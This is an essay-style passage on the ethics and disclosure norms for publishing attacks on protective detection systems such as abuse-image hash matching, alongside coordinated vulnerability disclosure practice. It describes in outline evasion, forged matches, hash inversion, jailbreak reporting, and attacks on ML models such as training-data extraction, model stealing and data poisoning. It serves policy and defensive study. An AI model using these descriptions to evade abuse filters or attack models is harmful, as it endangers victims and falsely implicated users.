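# Publishing attacks on detection systems that protect people: ethics and disclosure norms

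## Which detection systems protect people, and what does attacking one mean?

Online services run automated systems to find images that hurt people, including child sexual abuse images, intimate pictures shared without consent, and faked photographs passed off as real. A protective detection system is an automated system whose failure harms people other than its operator, such as the child in a photograph or a person falsely suspected. Security researchers test these systems, as they do browsers and payment cards, and sometimes find that they can fool one.

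Suppose a researcher finds that changes too small to see can stop a large platform's filter from recognising an abuse image. The filter's maker could use that finding to repair it, but people who share such images could use it to evade the filter. The researcher can tell the maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing, which software researchers call coordinated disclosure. The researcher can also publish everything at once, publish only part of it, or keep quiet. It is hard to choose sensibly without knowing how the system works and who gets hurt when it fails.

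### The main kinds of system

Hash matching finds images already identified as illegal. An organisation with legal authority to hold abuse images computes a short code, called a hash, from each one and gives platforms the list. Each platform computes a hash from every upload in the same way and flags the upload if its hash is close to one on the list. The platform does not need a copy of the illegal images, which matters because the law tightly restricts who may hold them.

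In the United States, such a list comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation. By the end of 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Its analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list. This review is worth the effort because old material keeps coming back. One child's images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC, and fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025 were unique. Shared lists also exist for terrorist videos and intimate images. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) would recommend hash matching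 for intimate images on large general search services.

Hash matching cannot detect an image that nobody has listed, so services use classifiers for new images. These machine-learning models estimate from an image's content whether it belongs to a forbidden category. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI-generated abuse material, describes AI developers using both hash matching and classifiers to clean their training data. Generative AI has made new images a larger part of the problem, though the headline figures need careful reading. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI, but more than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon's checks of AI training data. About 182,000 involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images.

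Detectors of synthetic or altered images belong to image forensics, the set of methods for judging from an image or its attached data whether it is authentic. This judgment can matter a great deal in child abuse investigations. Offenders use generative models to edit existing abuse material, and Kale and colleagues point out that investigators may then struggle to tell whether a picture shows a child in danger now, a victim the police have already found, or a deepfake.

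Watermarks and provenance records mark an image when someone makes it. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture. A provenance record is signed data attached to the file that states where the image came from and how it was edited. C2PA, an open industry standard, is the usual example. Both depend on cooperation from the maker of the camera or image generator, so a missing mark proves little.

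### How hash matching works

The simplest kind of hash matches only exact copies. It has a very low error rate, but any change to the file changes the whole code. Farid (2021), in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing*, notes that altering one pixel is enough. After the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the killer's video within a day, and exact hashes would have missed every refilmed, edited or spliced copy. Police have the same problem with abuse images. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of Facebook's hashing tools, notes that people typically change such files slightly as they pass them on, by adding text or converting the format.

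So platforms use perceptual hashes, which are short codes computed so that similar-looking images get similar codes. Matching then takes four steps:

1. The software reduces the uploaded image, x, to a standard form, often a small grey version.
2. It computes the hash, H(x). In a teaching example from Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), the software cuts the picture into a grid of 25 squares and writes a 1 or a 0 for each, depending on whether the square is brighter or darker than average. The result is a code of 25 digits.
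3. It measures the distance d(H(x), H(y)) between that hash and the hash of each listed image, y. For codes made of ones and zeros, the distance can be the number of positions at which they differ.
4. It flags the upload if d(H(x), H(y)) is at most a threshold, t, for any image y on the list.

Farid illustrates the arithmetic with an even cruder hash, the average red, green and blue values in a picture. A photograph of a welder has the hash (92, 88, 73). A resized copy might have the hash (91, 88, 73), a distance of 1 from the original. A photograph of a sunflower has the hash (155, 153, 17), a straight-line distance of about 106 from the welder. Any threshold between those two distances would match the copy to the original without also matching the sunflower. Only about 16.8 million such hashes exist, far too few for all the pictures in the world, so real systems use much longer ones.

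These systems match pictures by visual similarity, without recognising what they show. In Ofcom's example, two very similar pictures of different hamburgers may match, while two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not. A match is therefore evidence that a picture resembles a listed image, and the service still has to decide what to do with it.

### Why the threshold matters

In an invented example, a list holds one image, whose hash is 64 ones and zeros. Users upload six pictures. Three are altered copies of the listed image: a resaved version at distance 3, a captioned one at 8, and a cropped one at 14. The other three are innocent holiday pictures at distances of 12, 19 and 31.

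| Threshold t | Altered copies missed, of 3 | Innocent images flagged, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 |

A missed copy is a false negative and a flagged holiday picture is a false positive. Raising t reduces false negatives but adds false positives. No value of t gets all six uploads right, because the innocent picture, at a distance of 12, is closer to the listed image than the cropped copy, at 14. A better hash function would separate copies from innocent pictures more clearly, but Ofcom knew of none that does so perfectly.

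The same thing happens with real software. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hash function, on 202,599 photographs of celebrities and compared every hash with every other. The collection contained at least 4,629 duplicates that PhotoDNA should have matched. At a threshold of 150, it missed 24.1% of them and made one false match. Raising the threshold to 175 reduced the misses to 17.8% but increased the false matches to 32.

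One false match is a very low rate per comparison, since a collection of that size contains about 20 billion pairs. But a platform with a list of millions of hashes makes millions of comparisons for each upload, and it receives uploads all day. The test may also overstate the rate, because celebrity portraits are mostly frontal faces and may resemble one another more than abuse images do. Microsoft has not published the threshold it uses. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold real abuse images for help with a proper test, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper.

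The operator chooses t, and the right value depends on the consequences of each kind of error. *PHASER*, an evaluation of perceptual hashes for forensic work, cites earlier research which suggested that a 1% false positive rate would overwhelm an examiner, while missing 1% of true matches might be tolerable. A platform with many moderators might accept more false alarms to miss fewer matches. Under Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse*, a provider that tunes its matching to catch as much as possible should take this into account when deciding how much of the flagged content people must check.

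### What an attack can demonstrate, and who pays

The errors described so far can happen without an attacker. An attack deliberately causes an error or extracts information that the system should not reveal. Attacks on hash matching can cause three harms.

Evasion means changing an image so that the system misses it. Most of the harm falls on the victims, because pictures of their abuse keep circulating on a service that would otherwise have removed them. Evasion also burdens investigators. NCMEC uses hash matching so that its staff don't have to view the same images repeatedly and can focus on newer ones, where a child may still be suffering. An old image that no longer matches looks new, so somebody has to examine it.

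A forged match is an innocent image made so that the system flags it. An attacker could send one to somebody else and leave that person to explain it. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, argue that this makes it easy to incriminate someone. "Incriminate" is probably too strong where a person checks the match before anyone calls the police, since the reviewer will find a harmless picture. Apple's withdrawn plan for scanning photographs with its NeuralHash function would have required around 30 matches before any review began. Even so, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe, users may lose their accounts and personal data during an appeal, and their reputations may suffer even if they win. A stranger will also have looked at their private pictures, and the platform has to pay for the reviewers' time. Ofcom adds that an attacker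 might tamper with a picture before it enters the list, so that the listed hash collides with a harmless image chosen in advance.

The remaining harm is leakage, where somebody recovers part of an image from its hash. This harms the people in the pictures, especially those who supplied the hash themselves. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people report explicit images of themselves from before they turned 18. It computes the hash on the user's device, without uploading the picture. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions, covering over 273,000 images and videos. It has told users that nobody can recreate an image from its hash.

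Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, tested that promise on celebrity photographs. They produced approximate pictures from the hashes alone, and these often showed the right hair colour, hair length and face shape. Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) examined PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and PDQ (the function that Take It Down uses) and found them notably resistant to reconstruction. Still, an approximate picture reveals more than the service told its users to expect.

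Other kinds of detection system are also open to evasion and forged matches. A fake that passes a forensic detector is an evasion, and it may harm the person it depicts or anyone who believes it. If an attacker makes the detector classify a genuine photograph as synthetic, that is a forged match, and the photographer may be accused of fraud. An attacker can do the equivalent to a watermarking scheme by removing the watermark from a generated image or forging one onto a real image.

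### How much the attacker knows

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows how the system works inside, and black-box if the attacker can only supply inputs and observe outputs. Results differ a good deal between the two. The 2024 robustness study found that the same three hash functions resisted black-box evasion well. Deryck and colleagues had worked out a mathematical description of a function that reproduces PhotoDNA's outputs on a large set of test images, and their attacks using it succeeded close to 100% of the time. These findings can both be true, at least for evasion, because Deryck and colleagues used knowledge that a black-box attacker lacks.

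Secrecy offers some protection, though it may not last. Leaked code lets outsiders run PhotoDNA, and researchers have extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone. Client-side scanning would put part of the system on every user's device, where it checks content before it is encrypted and sent. A paper that explains the inner workings of a secret function gives every later reader white-box knowledge of it. Ofcom calls this a conundrum because keeping everything secret makes the system harder to attack, but outside scrutiny could reduce its ordinary errors and increase public trust in it.

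An attack that works in the laboratory may also fail on a live platform. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) judged current perceptual hashes widely vulnerable, yet reported no known real-world attack in over a decade of use. This is weak reassurance, because a successful evasion produces no alert and is unlikely to appear in anyone's records.

### How this differs from an ordinary software bug

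People at risk from a flaw in a web browser can usually install the fix themselves. A warning helps them directly, because they can update the browser or stop using it for a while. There are exceptions to this pattern, such as hospital patients, who can't fix the server that holds their records.

A child in an abuse image has no such option. The child is not a customer of the hash-matching software and may not know that the picture is circulating. Someone who receives a forged match cannot patch anything either. Users of Take It Down can withhold their images from the service, and Hawkes and colleagues advise them to think carefully before reporting a picture that may never appear online. But users who withhold an image also give up the protection, and only the service can fix the leak.

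The fix may also be slow. A flaw is patchable if the maker can repair the system so that the attack stops working, and for some flaws that could mean replacing the hash function. Ofcom reported in 2022 that nobody knew how to convert a list of hashes from one function to another, so somebody would have to compute the new list from the original images. According to Kale and colleagues, few bodies other than reporting hotlines and law enforcement may lawfully hold those images. Platforms using the old list would then have to switch to the new one.

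## How does coordinated disclosure work in software security?

Software makers and researchers developed coordinated disclosure for flaws that a maker can fix with an update. It aims to get the fix to users before attackers learn about the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and makers work with each other, publishes a widely used guide. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* (CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure) reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know what, and when?

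### From private report to public credit

A typical case has seven steps.

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately, with enough detail for somebody else to reproduce it. The report can go straight to the maker or, as Microsoft (2010) defined the process, to a coordinator who passes it on. Privacy keeps the flaw from attackers while no fix exists.
2. The maker acknowledges the report, so that the researcher knows somebody is dealing with it. Researchers care about this a good deal. In a US government survey from 2016, which Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, cites, 70% expected regular updates from the maker, while most did not expect money.
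3. The maker reproduces the flaw to check that it is real, then decides how urgent it is. This takes more work than it used to. In Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company reports 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, now that people use AI agents to find flaws and write them up.
4. The maker builds and tests a fix, and the researcher checks it. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has seen first patches that were incomplete or that introduced a new flaw.
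5. Both sides keep quiet until a set date. This embargo starts with the report and typically lasts 90 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as the embargo gets longer and more people know.
6. The maker, the researcher or both publish an advisory, which describes the flaw and tells users where to get the fix. Users still have to install it.
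7. The maker credits the researcher and often pays a reward, which gives researchers a reason to bring the next flaw to the maker too. Google will automatically publish reports submitted after 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix. Researchers can choose to stay anonymous.

If attackers are already using the flaw, CERT/CC advises everyone to end the embargo at once and publish whatever guidance they have, because secrecy then mostly keeps information from the victims.

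Sometimes the maker doesn't answer. CERT/CC suggests giving the maker the benefit of the doubt and trying again, since people have usually turned to other work. A coordinator can also try. If nothing works, the researcher may publish, but CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* recommends first sending the maker a draft of the advisory as a last warning, which takes little effort.

A maker may also refuse to fix the flaw. Project Zero then publishes the details, because it no longer treats the report as a security matter that needs secrecy. This gives the maker a reason to think carefully before dismissing a report.

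The international standard on disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, covers how a maker should receive reports and publish advisories. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the investigation and repair between those two steps. CERT/CC adapted its own list of phases from ISO/IEC 30111.

### The argument over secrecy and deadlines

HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes two extremes, telling everyone everything at once and never telling anyone. Secrecy can keep attackers from using a flaw they don't know about, but it fails if they find the flaw themselves, and it gives the maker little reason to fix it quickly. Full disclosure lets users protect themselves immediately, but it also gives attackers the details on the same day. Microsoft (2015) acknowledged that supporters of full disclosure believe publicity pushes makers to fix flaws.

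Coordinated disclosure was the compromise, but it didn't settle who decides when the researcher has waited long enough. In Microsoft's 2010 version, the researcher waits while the software's maker prepares fully tested updates. Google's researchers worked this way for over a decade before Project Zero and were disappointed, because many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

A fixed deadline gives the maker a reason to repair a flaw promptly. Delaying the repair saves the maker engineering time while its users unknowingly carry the risk, but if the maker misses the deadline, customers will learn that it had three months' warning and did not fix the flaw. The deadline works only if makers believe it will be enforced, so Project Zero rarely makes exceptions. By July 2025, it had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor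 hardware.

Project Zero's record looks good. Of the 2,131 flaws it had counted under the 90-day deadline by July 2025, 95 (about 4.5%) had become public without a fix. One maker responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. However, these are the team's own figures, and they have no comparison group. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for bugs that other researchers reported.

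The main disagreement is about what attackers already know. If only the maker and the researcher know of a flaw, a slow and careful repair does little harm. Google (2015) argued that attackers often already know of flaws in important products, because they invest far more in finding them than defenders do. How often attackers find the same flaws as researchers is very hard to measure, and Project Zero admits that it cannot be sure whether they have found any given one.

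Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that each report usually covers only one of several flaws an attacker would need, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably manage without the report. This defence is reasonable for complicated browser bugs. It is much weaker for flaws that take little extra work to exploit, and Project Zero itself says that opportunistic attackers wait for those. An image change that defeats a filter may work without any other flaw, and some flaws of this kind cannot be fixed by any deadline.

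### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

In 2020 Project Zero tried publishing every flaw 90 days after reporting it. Willis (2021) announced a gentler rule, "90+30", which gave users 30 days to install a fix before the details came out, if the maker had met the 90-day deadline. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would publicly name the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. This was meant to help companies that build on other companies' code, since they often learn of a problem late.

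Project Zero dropped 90+30 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) describes the replacement, "Full X", where X is the number of days between report and publication. X is 90 now and will drop to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. The table shows the day the details would become public under each rule for the two examples in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

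| Rule | Maker releases the fix on day 47 | Maker releases the fix on day 83 |
|---|---|---|
| 90+30 | Day 77 | Day 113 |
| Full 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Full 60 | Day 60 | Day 60, before the fix |
| Full 30 | Day 30, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |

When a maker fixes a flaw quickly, Full 90 gives users more time to install the fix than the old rule did. In the first example, they get 43 days instead of 30. The later cuts to the deadline put pressure on makers. Under Full 30, a maker that takes 47 days will leave its users exposed for 17 days after the details are public.

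Project Zero blames large language models, which help attackers find flaws and so make it more likely that somebody else will discover a flaw during the embargo. The models also help attackers work out a flaw from its patch, so withholding the details for an extra 30 days no longer hides much. And the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it has no time to negotiate over each one. It still makes exceptions when attackers are already using a flaw, when somebody else has published the details, or when the maker asks for publication. It may occasionally allow more time for hardware.

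Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden switch to a 30-day deadline would expose unfixed bugs, and that some of them might stop trying. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, similarly warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers would burn out and give up. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline. Both could be right, because a deadline speeds up a maker that has been slow to fix bugs but doesn't provide staff for a volunteer project that has none.

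Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. From January 2027, the deadline will be 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. If a software maker doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. It will also agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update and for flaws that require a change to a technical specification. Hash functions are also slow to replace, so a flaw in one might call for a similar exception.

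OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a similar expectation but chose the opposite policy. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it set no deadline by default because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which software makers might need more time to fix. The right deadline depends on both how long repairs take, which was OpenAI's concern, and how soon someone else will find the same bug, which was the concern of Anthropic and Project Zero.

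### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

In spring 2026, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse gave up on coordinating with Microsoft. The researcher's first release came without warning in early April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits*. By late May, the researcher had published details and demonstration code for six Windows flaws that were unpatched at the time.

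Four of the six exploits involved security controls. BlueHammer and RedSun used Defender, the malware scanner built into Windows, to take full control of a computer. UnDefend disabled Defender, and YellowKey bypassed BitLocker, which encrypts drives. The other two, GreenPlasma and MiniPlasma, gave an attacker similar control through other parts of Windows. Attackers soon used BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend against real targets.

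Microsoft responded on 27 May with a blog post, *A shared responsibility* (2026), calling the release of working code for unpatched flaws "never justifiable". The company also said its Digital Crimes Unit, which pursues cybercriminals, would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Many researchers took this as a threat to prosecute people for publishing.

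The move drew fierce criticism. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's programme for rewarding researchers, said it would make researchers distrust the company and leave everyone less safe, in remarks quoted by HotHardware's *Microsoft Faces Backlash Over Criminal Probe Threat Against Security Researcher*. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft analyst, did not endorse the releases but objected to calling them criminal. He pointed out that Microsoft had hired people who published unpatched flaws, and that GitHub, the code-sharing site Microsoft owns, still hosted exploits for competitors' products after removing this researcher's account.

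Microsoft replied within days; SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* dates the statement to 1 June. The company said it did not intend to pursue people for conducting or publishing security research, but would work with the police when somebody broke the law and caused real harm to customers. Nightmare Eclipse suggested that Microsoft had already taken legal action.

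Microsoft and the researcher disagree about how the reporting channel failed. Microsoft says nobody shared the details of these flaws with it before release. According to SC Media's *Microsoft denies legal action against researchers after slamming BlueHammer publisher*, the researcher says he had tried to report flaws properly and Microsoft deleted his reporting account without explanation. He also complained of unanswered messages and unpaid rewards. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the researchers' advocacy group disclose.io, also describes slow handling and a demand for a video of an exploit.

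Both versions could be true, because Microsoft is talking about the published flaws, while *Policy Pulse* describes the releases as retaliation for how Microsoft had treated earlier reports. But Simpson writes that the researcher claimed to have reported the published flaws as well, while SecurityWeek says he had not. The public record does not settle whether he did. Even if Microsoft did close the account, a researcher in that position can still go through a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

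In August, TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns* reported a tenth unpatched flaw. In September the researcher identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri and said he had worked at the Microsoft Security Response Center, the office that receives such reports. *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) covers his account of his dismissal and a lawsuit. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) reports another Defender exploit soon afterwards. This dispute between a company and its former employee is a poor guide to how outside researchers usually fare.

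The case is still useful evidence about full disclosure. Microsoft had dealt with four of the six flaws by the time HotHardware covered the backlash, so repairs followed publication fairly quickly. The case cannot show that publication sped up the repairs, because nobody knows how quickly Microsoft would have acted on private reports. Attackers had also used three of the flaws by then, which shows that publishing working code carries a real danger.

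The anger at Microsoft also had a practical basis. In the 2016 survey, 60% of researchers gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a maker, so a company that frightens researchers may get fewer private reports. The same survey found that 92% had used some form of coordinated disclosure, and that those who went public instead had often done so after communication broke down.

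In an essay about an earlier case, which *Policy Pulse* also summarises, Casey Ellis separates the decision to go public from the decision to allow no embargo. The distinction applies here too, because someone who has given up on a vendor can still set a publication date, warn users and withhold working exploit code.

### How machine-learning researchers adopted the norm

Machine-learning researchers adopted the first step of coordinated disclosure, private notice. Many of them study adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model misreads them. Some propose defences, and others try to break them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences using attacks designed for each one. They notified the researchers behind each defence, and twelve of the thirteen groups replied.

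Twelve replies is an excellent response rate, but it is weak evidence about how the maker of a deployed abuse filter would respond. Academic authors have an easier job than a software company does. They can reply by checking whether the attack was fair, and they usually have no customers waiting for a patch, so private notice to them works mainly as a check on accuracy. The maker of a deployed filter would have to repair it while people were trying to get past it.

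AI companies have since opened channels for reporting flaws in their models. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that model developers need a way to share serious risks and remedies with each other, using software disclosure as its example. For outside researchers, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates ordinary security bugs from safety problems such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what it was built to refuse. Jailbreak reports go to a different address and need enough detail for Anthropic to reproduce the problem.

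Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) adds a form for universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across many harmful requests. The form covers only those that draw out information about biological threats. Putting the most dangerous failures first makes sense, but researchers who find other kinds of flaws have to report them to the general address.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them. AI companies would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and would promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. The paper also called for a shared system to pass each report to everyone it might affect, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's.

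CERT/CC coordinates disclosure when several software products contain the same faulty component. Hash matching needs the same kind of coordination because many platforms use the same few hash functions, so a researcher who reports an evasion to only one platform leaves the others unwarned.

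## When does publishing an attack prevent more harm than it causes?

Publishing an attack gives the same information to people who want to misuse it and people who want to stop them. Publication reduces harm only if the defenders gain more. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) identify what determines which side gains more, and warn that the answer for ordinary software may not hold for AI.

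Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute about GPT-2, a text-generating model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also used arguments from that field. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it to show that an attacker could do the same. One of the students objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, when software researchers often wait about one month. Shevlane and Dafoe thought people were applying these arguments to AI without checking whether publishing AI research is like disclosing a software bug.

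### What attackers and defenders gain

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have had the method anyway, whether by working it out themselves or by hearing about it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Researchers often add that another team will publish the method soon. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right, since otherwise every team could justify publishing by saying that another would.

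To benefit from published research, attackers have to read it, understand it and put it to use. Some papers contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without expensive equipment or much more expertise. Work meant for defence can help attackers too, since describing how a detector works also shows them how to avoid it.

The people who gain most from publication are skilled enough to use a method but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing code extends the zone to people with little skill, whereas experts could rebuild the code from the paper. The zone is probably wide for attacks on abuse-image filters, because few of the people who share such images are likely to be experts in image hashing.

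Publishing an attack does little to help the maker of a detection system who already knew about the flaw. It helps more if the flaw was one of many that nobody had noticed. The benefit also depends on how many more people start working on a fix and whether a good one exists. A superficial flaw may be easy to remove, but some weaknesses are part of the system's basic design. If a flaw can't be fixed, defenders may still be able to detect the attack and deter people from using it.

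Any solution then has to reach the people who need it. The owner of a website can change its code in one place, but thousands of building owners would have to replace their own door locks.

Shevlane and Dafoe count only the effect on deliberate misuse. Publishing research has other benefits, such as scientific progress, which could justify it even when it helps attackers more than defenders.

Most of these factors favor publishing attacks on ordinary software. Makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many devices install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.

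Locks are much harder to fix after an attack is published. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. By his own account, the only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing such attacks was normal in his own field, computer security.

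Abuse-image filters run on the servers of a fairly small number of companies, which could install a good fix about as easily as they update a website. But replacing the hash function would be harder, because every list that depends on it would have to be replaced too.

### Why flaws in AI can be hard to fix

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt the software answer mainly because AI is often misused to exploit people's habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The scam worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that is very hard to give up and that no software company can patch.

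Shevlane and Dafoe saw two problems with relying on automated detection to solve this. First, attackers can train a generator against a detector until it gets past, which is a reason not to give everyone a copy of the detector. Grover's developers, who built the model to write fake news, found that after their detector had filtered its articles, the remaining ones were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them. Second, a detector may be impractical to run. Catching the fake executive might require a system that monitors everybody's calls and sometimes flags real people as fakes.

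They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But the argument that social habits are hard to change doesn't transfer well to hash matching, because someone who gets an altered image past a filter is exploiting a calculation, which companies can change. If these flaws are hard to fix, the reason must be technical.

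*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why flaws in machine-learning models can be hard to repair. A model gets its behaviour from data, so there is rarely a faulty line of code to correct. The brief describes a competition to stop small changes to images from fooling a classifier. The winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, it needed extra training on more than a billion images, and the same kinds of change still fooled it more than half the time. Cost can also prevent a repair. OpenAI left a known bug in GPT-3 because it did not think the bug was serious enough to justify retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

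Fixing one weakness may also create another. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank from an image classifier but easier to make the classifier detect a tank that isn't there. Similarly, if a platform raises its hash-matching threshold to catch more altered copies, forging a match becomes easier.

Lohn and Hoffman also point out that many models adapt to their users, so an attack on one person's phone may fail on another's. But platforms that use hash matching share a few functions, so one attack or repair can affect many companies.

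*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) suggests that the general problem has got worse. It argues that large language models have no single well-defined task to secure, and that goals such as making a model produce "harmful" responses are hard to define formally. This makes it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. Hash matching at least avoids that difficulty, since anyone with access to the function can check whether an altered copy still matches the original.

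Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing attacks on AI systems loses much of its benefit because the systems are hard to repair. Lohn and Hoffman agree that repair is hard, but they want researchers to tell users more, because users have to manage a risk that the maker can't remove. They also want more disclosures to include working demonstrations, which security teams need for testing their own systems. They consider this fairly safe because machine-learning attacks are unreliable outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher might fail if a single video frame shows the launcher at the wrong angle.

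Their advice works best when the user bears the risk and can do something about it. Someone who learns that their phone's face recognition is easy to fool can turn it off. The user of an abuse filter is a platform, while most of the harm falls on the child in the picture. The platform's security team may well need a demonstration, but a researcher can send one privately.

The claim that attacks are unreliable is also weaker here, because an uploader may need to get a picture past the filter only once, while a missile launcher has to fool the camera repeatedly. And the white-box attacks on PhotoDNA were very reliable, at least in the laboratory.

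### Carlini's rule

Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers who broke the thirteen published defences, proposed a simpler test in *Why I attack* (2024). He places flaws on a spectrum according to how hard they are to fix, from those that can be patched to those where nothing the maker does will protect people who have already relied on the system. The closer a flaw is to the patchable end, the longer the researcher should wait before publishing.

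His example of an unpatchable flaw is a break in AES, a standard encryption method. People could switch to a better method, but anyone who had saved files encrypted with the old one could now read them. Delaying publication would only let more people encrypt their secrets with a broken method.

The table shows how he handled some of his own discoveries.

| What he could do | What the people responsible could do | What he did |
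|---|---|---|
| Extract training data from ChatGPT | Change the service | Gave OpenAI 90 days, then published |
| Steal part of a language model through a company's service | Change the service | Published after OpenAI had installed a fix |
| Slip malicious pictures into training data by buying expired web domains | Check that the pictures had not changed | Told the datasets' owners, who installed a fix before he published |
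| Break a proposed scheme for encrypting private data | Nothing for data already released | Published as soon as possible |

Carlini published three of these attacks, even though the people he warned had fixed the particular weakness, because he wanted others to avoid the same kind of mistake. When he found routine flaws in individual websites, he usually reported them without publishing them, because nobody would learn much from them.

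He also thought somebody else would discover the model-stealing attack, and another researcher published it independently a week after he did. On Shevlane and Dafoe's account, the chance that a criminal would have found the attack counts in favour of publishing, but the other researcher's publication does not. The independent discovery is still some evidence that a criminal could have found it.

The encryption case shows that Carlini's rule depends on more than patchability. Quick publication helped because the scheme was new and people could still choose not to use it. If everyone had already released their data, or had no alternative to the scheme, a warning would have prevented much less harm. Carlini acknowledges that other considerations matter, but says he is concentrating on patchability.

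### The Glaze case

Carlini wrote the essay while defending an attack on Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, after one of Glaze's makers questioned his motives. Glaze is not a detection system, but artists rely on it for protection and suffer if it fails, so the choice about disclosure is similar.

Glaze is a response to style mimicry, in which somebody trains an image generator on one artist's pictures to imitate that artist. According to the Glaze Project, artists lose commissions and their reputations suffer as a result. Glaze makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. For example, a charcoal portrait still looks realistic to a person, but an AI model may process it as something like an abstract painting. A model trained on such pictures should learn the wrong style.

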